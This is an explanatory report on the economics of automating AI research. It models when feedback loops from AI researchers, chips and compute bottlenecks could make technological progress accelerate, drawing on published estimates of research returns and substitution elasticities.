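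The other bottleneck is coordinating the researchers' thinking. A million AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, divide up the promising directions and fit their work together. Trammell expects this to be much easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. That could greatly raise the limit on how many researchers can work together productively, but perhaps only once, and a growing population of researchers might reach the new limit too.

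Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI systems could speed up research by becoming better researchers as well as more numerous, and developers could eventually make them think in more varied ways than a human team does. He objects that the usual evidence omits a number that hardly anyone has tried to measure.

He suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would record how much progress each group made in a fixed time, at what size extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way, and how much that size rose with better coordination tools. But a group that gets further also reaches harder problems, which would mix up λ with β. Researchers could avoid this by timing how long each group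 takes to reach the same level of efficiency. If four agents needed half as long as one, λ would be 0.5 over that range. If the time stopped falling beyond some group size, that size would be the ceiling.

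## Does declining research productivity rule out accelerating improvement?

When research productivity falls, a fixed number of researchers produces less and less percentage growth. But if AI systems do the research, every improvement in the systems amounts to more or better researchers, so their number isn't fixed. The fishing-out parameter β, which economists estimated in fields staffed by people, measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. Whether an automated field would speed up depends on how that added difficulty compares with the extra research effort the advance supplies.

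### The same β with human and AI researchers

The idea production function links research effort to progress:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here E is research effort from people or AI systems, and λ is again the return to simultaneous effort.

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as staff and budgets. Suppose that rate is n. If technology advances too quickly, ideas get harder to find faster than the staff grows, and progress slows down. If it advances slowly, the growing staff speeds it up. Growth settles where the two effects cancel:

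growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × n

The ratio λ/β is r, the return to research effort. In the American economy, an r of 0.32 and growth in research effort of about 5% a year give productivity growth of 1.6% a year. In computer chips, an r of 5 and growth in research effort of 7% a year give 35% a year. If research effort stopped growing, productivity growth would fade toward zero in both, though much more gradually in chips.

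Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their effort is proportional to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = α × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ/β is above one. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which gives these figures when λ is one:

| Case | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last, fixed human staff | Same, AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
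| American economy | 3.1 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Threshold | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.57 |

In the chip case, research productivity falls by 13% when the transistor count doubles, but the AI workforce doubles too. Growth is therefore 2 × 0.87 = 1.74 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.57 times as long. In the economy, research productivity falls by 88% when technology doubles, so doubling the workforce still leaves growth at less than a quarter of its old rate.

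Research productivity falls in both cases, so we can't tell from the decline alone whether an automated field would accelerate. With a β of 0.2, chip companies had to hire 18 times as many researchers, but a fully automated chip industry with the same β could speed up if its research effort really rose in proportion to the transistor count. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, similarly notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while comparable advances take more and more work.

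Yudkowsky's old calculation, in which chip speed became infinite at 36 months, set β to zero. Using the chip estimate of 0.2 instead delays that point only to about 42 months. The calculation's assumption that chip research needs only faster chips is more doubtful than its value for β.

A lower λ makes both the slowdown in the economy and the speedup in chips more gradual. With λ at 0.3 and β reduced in the same proportion, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the previous one in the economy and 0.85 times as long in chips.

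### Why several weak loops can add up

So far we have assumed that a technology speeds up only its own development. AI research has more than one feedback loop, since better chips also help software researchers and a richer economy can buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues add up these loops to find the percentage by which the yearly amount of new technology rises when the level of technology is 1% higher. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate increases as technology advances.

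The simplest case has two terms. Past progress makes new discoveries easier or harder, which contributes 1 − β. Better AI also adds research effort, which contributes λ if effort is proportional to A. With λ = 1, the sum is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 for chips and −2.1 + 1 = −1.1 for the economy. Requiring the sum to exceed one is the same as requiring λ to exceed β.

The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its steps. If doubling algorithmic efficiency produces only half a doubling of AI capability, and doubling capability produces only half a doubling of research output, the loop contributes 0.25 instead of one. Cunningham and colleagues' tentative calibration puts present-day AI below the threshold.

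*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, applies the idea to a network of research sectors. Research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

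The following simplified version, an original calculation, shows how the terms add up. The effective labor of AI systems is the efficiency of their software, times the computing power a dollar buys, times the dollars that people spend on it. That spending grows with the economy. If the number of human workers is fixed, growth accelerates when

(s × r for software) + (h × r for hardware) + (g × r for other research ÷ labor's share of income) + w > 1

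where s, h and g are the shares of software, hardware and other research that AI does, and w is its share of the human work in ordinary production.

In the hardware term, if AI does 20% of hardware research, doubling its effective labor raises total hardware research effort by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. If r is 5, that increase in effort produces one full doubling in hardware. This doubles AI's effective labor again, so the loop exactly sustains itself. The software term works the same way, with a lower r.

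The third term covers research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Its r is only 0.32, but higher output also lets people invest in more machines, which raises output further. Dividing by labor's share of income, about two-thirds, accounts for this. In the last term, AI produces goods and services directly, and some of the income pays for more AI.

| Loop | r | Strength if AI does all the work |
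| --- | --- | --- |
| Software research | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 5.0 |
| Other research | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary production | | 1.0 |
| All four | | 7.5 |

For improvement to accelerate, AI needs to do about 13% of the work (1 ÷ 7.5) if it does the same share everywhere. The threshold is 17% (1 ÷ 6) if only software and hardware research are automated, and 20% if only hardware research is. Automating software research alone only just reaches the threshold even if AI does all of it, and published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of one.

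A modest amount of automation outside software research can therefore determine whether improvement accelerates. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors led to a singularity within six years. In the simplified sum, the software loop contributes 1.0 and the other three loops together contribute 0.32, including 0.25 from hardware research.

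### How much depends on chips

Hardware research supplies two-thirds of the total strength, so the low thresholds depend mainly on its r of 5. If that r were 1, AI would have to do 29% of the work everywhere instead of 13%.

An r of 5 may be too high for this purpose because it leaves out the growing power of the computers that chip designers use. Suppose computers had always done a fifth of chip research and their output had grown as fast as the transistor count. Total research effort would then have grown by about 12.6% a year instead of 7%, and r would be 2.8. The threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 36%.

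If r were 5 and computers already did more than a fifth of chip research, as the calculation defines that share, chip progress should have accelerated without any added researchers. Instead, companies had to keep hiring researchers to maintain the pace, so either computers did a smaller share of the research or r was lower.

Crossing the threshold doesn't imply sudden change either, because growth rates rise slowly when the sum is only slightly above one. Improved hardware also has to be manufactured before anyone can run AI systems on it, and the sum doesn't include that delay.

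### What if some tasks still need people?

The calculation assumes that research tasks can partly make up for each other. If AI does 20% of the tasks, doubling its output raises total research effort by 15%, however far people fall behind on the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) shows that, under this assumption, growth can become infinite in finite time without full automation. In one of the paper's examples, automating half the tasks in both production and research can be enough.

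But tasks may be complements, so that doing more of one helps little without doing more of the others. A laboratory with only one person to test hypotheses will not learn much faster with a million excellent hypotheses than with a thousand. In this case, Aghion and colleagues found, scarce human labor eventually limits growth, which does not explode unless AI does every task. A one-time increase in automation raises the level of technology but, if β is above zero, leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. They compare this to William Baumol's "cost disease", in which the sectors hardest to improve take up a growing share of the economy.

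Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, worked out how much such bottlenecks could limit progress. In his example, machines account for a third of a research project's time and a third of its budget, and people account for the rest. If the machines became infinitely good, their tasks would take no time and cost nothing. The project would take two-thirds as long, which would make progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it saved on the human tasks, whose budget would then be 1.5 times as large. Together these changes would make progress 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast.

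The result changes if AI takes over human tasks as well:

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible increase in the pace of research |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These figures assume that AI is infinitely good at every task that people don't do, including those that microscopes and other equipment do now. If AI improves only half of the tasks that people don't do, and the rest depend on equipment, buildings and materials, the first figure falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

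Even an infinitely productive AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold acceleration. If AI took over 60% of the tasks, the machines would need to become about a hundred times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, about ten times. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it performs a few of them. He expects the limits to differ by field. Cognitive work makes up nearly all of pure mathematics and software design, but drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

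The figures also describe only the initial acceleration. In the idea production function, a one-time increase in research effort by some factor eventually multiplies technology by that factor to the power r, and growth then returns to its old rate. For the economy, even a 225-fold increase in effective research would eventually make technology only about six times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. In chips, where r is much higher, the 2.25-fold increase would make it almost 60 times as advanced.

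### How strong is the evidence for bottlenecks?

Jones's figures use a harmonic average of the tasks, the rule computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster. He bases this choice partly on his 2019 study with Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that the harmonic average fit the median field. But that study compared people with each other, so its finding that a weak coauthor can hold back a strong one is indirect evidence about how human and machine tasks combine.

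Jones also points out that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones makes a similar comparison for the whole economy in *AI and Our Economic Future*. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration.

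This is good evidence that large gains in a few tasks don't produce equally large gains overall. It is weaker evidence about AI that keeps taking over new tasks, because ordinary computers left most tasks to people.

### Could automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The earlier analysis by Aghion and colleagues helps show how fast it must be. As AI takes over tasks, a fixed group of researchers can concentrate on fewer of them. With the harmonic average, halving the share of tasks that people do makes the group four times as effective, because half as many tasks need their attention and they can put twice as much effort into each.

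If AI took over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year, the effective number of researchers would grow by about 10% a year without any hiring, provided that the machines' output grew faster than that. With the economy's β of 3.1, productivity would grow by about 3.2% a year, roughly twice its usual rate. Growth would stay at 3.2% because the pace of automation is constant.

For growth to accelerate, automation has to keep up with capability. In an original calculation with the harmonic average, λ at one and machine effort proportional to A, AI must take over at least this share of the remaining human tasks each time A doubles:

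| β | Minimum share of remaining human tasks per doubling |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 29%, for steady growth only |

At a β of 0.2, AI has to take over only a 7% share of tasks per doubling of capability, but it has less time to do so as the doublings get shorter. If capability doubles every two years, AI has two years to take over the first 7%, and once capability doubles every month, it has one month for that doubling's share. When β is above one, no speed of automation would make this loop accelerate, because the machines' own research effort doesn't rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of ideas.

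The share of tasks done by people might also fall more slowly than these calculations require, because new tools can create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. Faster research in a few fields also may not speed up the whole economy, since overall growth depends heavily on the sectors that improve slowly. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. It matters most for the economic terms in the sum, since a software laboratory could accelerate its own research before the rest of the economy changed much.

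### Waiting for the next generation

Even with every task automated, an improvement can't speed up research until someone has built it into a working system. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a model of AI development. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = (recursive gain × share that gets through) ÷ hardening

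The recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Some of this gain may be lost, for example because researchers can't test every idea the AI produces. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. The reproduction number is the remaining gain divided by hardening. If it is above one, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. When AI research effort is proportional to capability, the remaining gain is λ and hardening is β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, or r.

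Burtsev shows that the delay limits how fast this amplification can be, however much research a laboratory does. Its growth rate can't exceed

ln(reproduction number) ÷ delay

which means that an extra improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each generation. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, its effect can double at most every six months. With a reproduction number of 1.2, that takes at least 1.9 years. A laboratory that wants to go faster has to shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback.

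A fixed delay also removes the infinity in the simpler model. Research over the next six months depends on AI systems that already exist, so it can produce only a finite amount of progress. That amount can still be very large. If the reproduction number stays at 2, the total number of doublings can double with each generation. A laboratory that has improved its systems a thousandfold, or by about ten doublings, could reach twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement, one generation later.

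In practice, the reproduction number would probably change over time. Burtsev models a research approach with a ceiling, near which progress becomes much harder. In this model, the reproduction number can rise above one for a while and then fall back. He simulated several cases with a six-month delay and recorded when AI got 50% and 80% of the way to the ceiling. The peaks in the table follow from his formula.

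| Peak reproduction number | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 96 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose these parameters to illustrate the possibilities, so the dates aren't forecasts. Feedback well below the threshold still brings the second milestone forward by 22 years. In the third case, the reproduction number barely exceeds one and drops below it again before AI is halfway to the ceiling, but the second milestone arrives about 70 years early. A short, weak period of self-amplification can therefore matter a great deal. It can also be hard to notice, since near the threshold it looks much like ordinary rapid progress.

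Measuring one company at a time could miss the threshold. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and, through published results or shared tools, 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one. Burtsev's condition for several laboratories therefore depends both on what each does internally and on how freely they learn from each other.

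## How large are the returns to research on AI software, and does computing power limit them?

If AI systems take over research on AI software, whether progress accelerates depends largely on r for that research. Most published central estimates of r lie between about 0.8 and 2, close enough to the threshold that a correction by a factor of two or three could change the answer. Limits on computing power may require a correction that large, because researchers test ideas by training models, and a laboratory that gains a million artificial researchers doesn't gain more chips for training.

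### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues applied the method they had used on the American economy to several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value slightly above one is quite possible. Each test also uses computing power, so the estimate applies when ideas and tests increase together. More ideas with the same number of tests would presumably achieve less.

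The other fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), linear programming, and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true). The median estimate of r was above one in all four, but the true value could be below one in any of them. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of publishing researchers, effectively a single observation. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight because the chess data are better.

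Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of progress for a feedback loop. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much computing power each one uses while running. But the computer vision data measure the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many trials it needs.

### Estimates for AI

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson focused on language models. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running such a model has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running efficiency, and concluded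 that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort.

A six-month doubling time means a fourfold gain each year, so r would be one only if research effort quadrupled each year too. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, according to figures from Cunningham and colleagues. If staff were the only input, r would be between 1.3 and 2.

Language models may be a favorable case for returns to software research. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, in which close to half of the algorithm families saw basically no improvement on large problems over several decades.

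Davidson and Houlden start instead from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the best data available, and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterward |
| --- | --- |
| Starting estimate, computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
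| The scale of the hardware stops growing (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The figure doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 because laboratories can use a gain in training efficiency to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. Davidson and Houlden judge that doubling training efficiency, when used this way, is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers. This is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

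The cut from 3 to 1.7 adjusts for ideas that work only on bigger hardware than was available before. One analysis found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it tracked efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which removes most of the benefit of growing hardware.

Most of these adjustments are judgments. The increases nearly triple the measured 1.4, and the cuts then remove 70% of the result, so the final 1.2 depends more on the adjustments than on the measurement. Davidson and Houlden put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6 and spread probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of the probability then lies above one, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60% chance of initial acceleration.

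In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using publications in each field as a proxy for research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above one, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below one, in one case to 0.38.

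Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that if r stayed at this level after full automation and nothing else limited progress, software progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They use the average λ from the same estimates, 1.4. At that value, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic.

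In an original calculation, lowering λ to 0.3 while keeping r the same means the tenfold speedup takes about six years and requires software to improve a trillionfold instead of about 360-fold.

### Holding computing power fixed

Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, rather than publications. The continuous growth rates were about 1.3 a year for computing power (3.7-fold), 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for the training efficiency of language models (threefold).

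To combine the two inputs, they weight each by its share of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives computing a share of 59%. A broader count gives 75%, so they use two-thirds:

growth of research input = (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

This r describes what happens when staff and computing power both grow. After automation, better software would supply more researchers but no more chips. The weights correspond to a formula for research effort:

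research effort = (computing power)^(2/3) × (researchers)^(1/3)

If the number of researchers doubles and computing power stays fixed, effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a log scale. The return to adding researchers alone is therefore a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The same growth rates give very different values of r, depending on the role of computing power.

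| Treatment of computing power | Calculation | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored, so that staff get credit for all progress | 1.1 ÷ 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Counted as an input that keeps growing | 1.1 ÷ 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Counted as an input, then held fixed | 0.96 ÷ 3 | 0.32 |

An estimate has to start above three to stay above one after this correction. The publication-based estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also correct for a fixed supply of experiments, but they reduce their figure by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If they had cut it to a third and kept their later adjustments in the same proportion, their median would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

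Much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on this correction. The correction assumes that a laboratory's budget shows how much each input matters, which is true if the laboratory spends every dollar where it helps most. It also assumes that researchers and computing power are moderately good substitutes for each other, and the answer changes if they are much better or worse ones.

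### How good are the data?

Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about their measures of research inputs. Publications on language models leave out work in other fields that language models later borrowed. For example, residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, owe a lot to research on computer vision. Using OpenAI's staff and computers instead leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at the laboratories. Including it would therefore lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r.

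They had even less information about the output. They knew only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they had to assume the rate was constant. It may have risen when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Chan and colleagues add that existing estimates are based on training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for efficiency in running models. The estimates may also understate the value of capability, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. But the estimates could also be too high, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on that growth.

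More recent figures leave r near the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute each triple every year, which makes r equal to one before any correction for fixed computing power. They calculate that for progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9%, and are probably too optimistic. At 9%, the whole loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs, although Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

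Outsiders also can't calculate how fast total research effort is growing now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, but no laboratory has published how much it spends on running these systems.

### Can thought replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and a laboratory responds by using 2% more of it per researcher, σ is 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The formula with fixed exponents of two-thirds and one-third has a σ of exactly 1.

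When the inputs are complements, there is a ceiling on what extra thought can achieve with fixed computing power. If both inputs are equally important at the start, an unlimited supply of researchers multiplies research effort by

2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

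Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Complementarity this strong would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after a very large speedup. The maximum speedup depends on the starting weights, and falls from 32-fold to about 8-fold if computing power starts with a weight of two-thirds.

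Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power. They tested whether laboratories used more computing power per employee when it became cheaper relative to wages.

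Computing power became much cheaper, and the laboratories increased their use of it proportionally more than its price fell. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, and fixed computing power wouldn't prevent an explosion if r were high enough.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. An idea that works in a tiny model may fail in a huge one, so a laboratory may have to test it at close to full size. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which makes no sense in the model but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

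The two versions disagree because computing power became cheaper while full-sized experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing power falls by 90% and the largest training run grows 100-fold, for example, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. In both versions, the laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. If the relevant price is that of computing power, which fell, they were shifting their spending toward something that had become cheaper, as firms do with substitutes. If it is the price of a full-sized experiment, which rose, they were devoting more of their budgets to experiments even as these became more expensive, so they must have found them hard to do without.

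It is hard to tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. An error in that fraction doesn't matter if it is the same every year. But a constant fraction also fixes the number of full-sized experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

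The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. At 0.89, the inputs are complements and the ceiling applies, but it would be several hundredfold if the inputs started with equal weights.

Laboratories' chip purchases give some reason to doubt that σ is far below one for the raw amount of computing power. Laboratories have increased their computing power per employee by orders of magnitude. If computing power and staff were strong complements, staff would have become the bottleneck and more chips would have been nearly worthless, yet the laboratories kept buying them. This argument doesn't apply to full-sized experiments, because their number grew much less.

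Davidson and Houlden draw a different conclusion from the idea that full-sized experiments are what count. Laboratories' budgets have grown, but they haven't been able to run more of these experiments because the experiments have grown too. Past progress therefore came from a roughly constant number of full-sized experiments, and a laboratory with fixed computing power could also run a roughly constant number. If the number of experiments didn't grow, staff was the only input that grew in Ho and Whitfill's figures, so r is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3, and needs no further correction.

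That original calculation assumes a σ of one. If σ were close to zero, the staff laboratories added would have contributed almost nothing to past progress either, and it would be hard to explain why laboratories kept hiring. The view that experiments must be full-sized therefore weakens the case for acceleration less than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, unless the progress came from the growing size of the experiments.

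### Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale

An earlier analysis estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind that figure. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order. Together, these improvements reduced the computing power needed less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test, including better training data, brought the total to less than 100-fold.

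Most of the missing gains seem to appear only in large models. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can compare all the words in a passage at once. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads words in order and keeps a running memory. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level, which took more computing power for both designs.

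Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and added the gain from a better balance between model size and amount of data, which also grows with scale. These two changes account for about a 1,300-fold improvement out of the 3,360-fold they can explain, or 88% on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and a better-tuned LSTM could have narrowed the gap. But the two changes still made up most of the explained gain when the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction.

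This creates a problem for any estimate of r that uses efficiency as its output. Suppose a laboratory makes no discoveries and trains larger transformers every year. Its algorithms seem to improve when measured against an LSTM of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of increasingly large models that share one design, a transformer that activates only part of its network for each word. The sequence's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers.

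The table shows how much r depends on the measure of efficiency, assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research inputs triple every year. The values of r are this report's own calculations, and they are only roughly comparable because the efficiency figures cover different periods.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.35-fold | 0.27 |
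| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.1-fold | 0.68 |
| Main training run (2024 estimate) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Even the largest of these falls to 0.7 if fixed computing power cuts it to a third.

If most gains need larger training runs, a laboratory with fixed computing power might find excellent algorithms that it can't use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is lower. Once algorithmic quality matches training compute, better algorithms alone don't increase capability.

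They also reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the laboratories expected more computing power every year and had little reason to look for anything else. A laboratory that couldn't get more computing power would search for ways to use small training runs better, as some academic groups already do. This reply is plausible, but we can't tell from the past record how productive that search would be.

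*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a theoretical model but leaves the limits from training compute and experimental compute to future research.

### How much computing power goes to experiments?

AI laboratories behave as though experiments are valuable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic training data and other work. OpenAI's projected spending for 2025 was about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

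Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from the leading companies. A company that knows what worked elsewhere evidently still has to work out how to make it work in its own models.

These figures could make the correction for fixed computing power larger. If all $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs counts as experimental compute, and staff cost $700 million, researchers account for 13% of the combined cost. Ho and Whitfill's method would then give an r of about 0.12 instead of 0.32. This estimate is probably too low, because the $700 million leaves out stock, which is a large part of these researchers' pay, and the $4.5 billion includes work other than experiments.

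A budget share suggests how much research would speed up if a laboratory had 1% more computing power, but it doesn't show what would happen if the laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers. That many researchers might plan experiments that nobody has time to plan today.

### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers already train series of small models and use the results to predict how a large one will perform. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because the number of useful experiments rises once and then stays fixed while the number of researchers grows. To remove the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

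An original calculation shows how fast the number of useful experiments must grow for progress to accelerate. Suppose computing power has a weight of two-thirds and r is 1.5 before the correction. Progress then accelerates if the number of useful experiments doubles more than half as often as capability does. If it doubles as often as capability, the correction disappears.

The history of the transformer is evidence both for and against this possibility. Its advantage looked modest in small models, so a laboratory that judged ideas only by their performance at that scale could have overlooked the most important one of the decade. Yet Gundlach and colleagues detected the growing advantage in models that are tiny by current standards by measuring how performance changed with size. But they already knew which design had won, while a laboratory would have to check the trend for every promising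 idea.

Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Forethought argues that this has happened throughout the recent history of AI and could let experiments and training runs keep getting faster on fixed hardware. Experiments on models of a given capability do need less computing power, but this doesn't increase the number of full-sized experiments, because a laboratory that uses all its computing power to train a better model has to test new ideas at that larger scale too.

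AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, find bugs before they waste a run, and stop unpromising runs early. Few studies have measured how much this would help, so the evidence is mostly the opinions of people who do the work. In one survey that Davidson and Houlden describe, five AI researchers estimated how much overall AI progress would speed up if a laboratory replaced each human researcher with 30 AI systems that were equally capable and thought 30 times as fast. The laboratory would then have 900 times as much thought with the same computers. The estimates averaged a fivefold speedup, which Davidson and Houlden translate into a tenfold speedup in software. A weight of one-third on thought predicts nearly the same software speedup, since 900^(1/3) is about 9.7.

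Other interviews suggest that computing power matters less. Researchers expected their progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. If computing power had a weight of two-thirds, the slowdown would be nearly 80%. Both sets of answers are guesses by small groups about conditions none of them has experienced.

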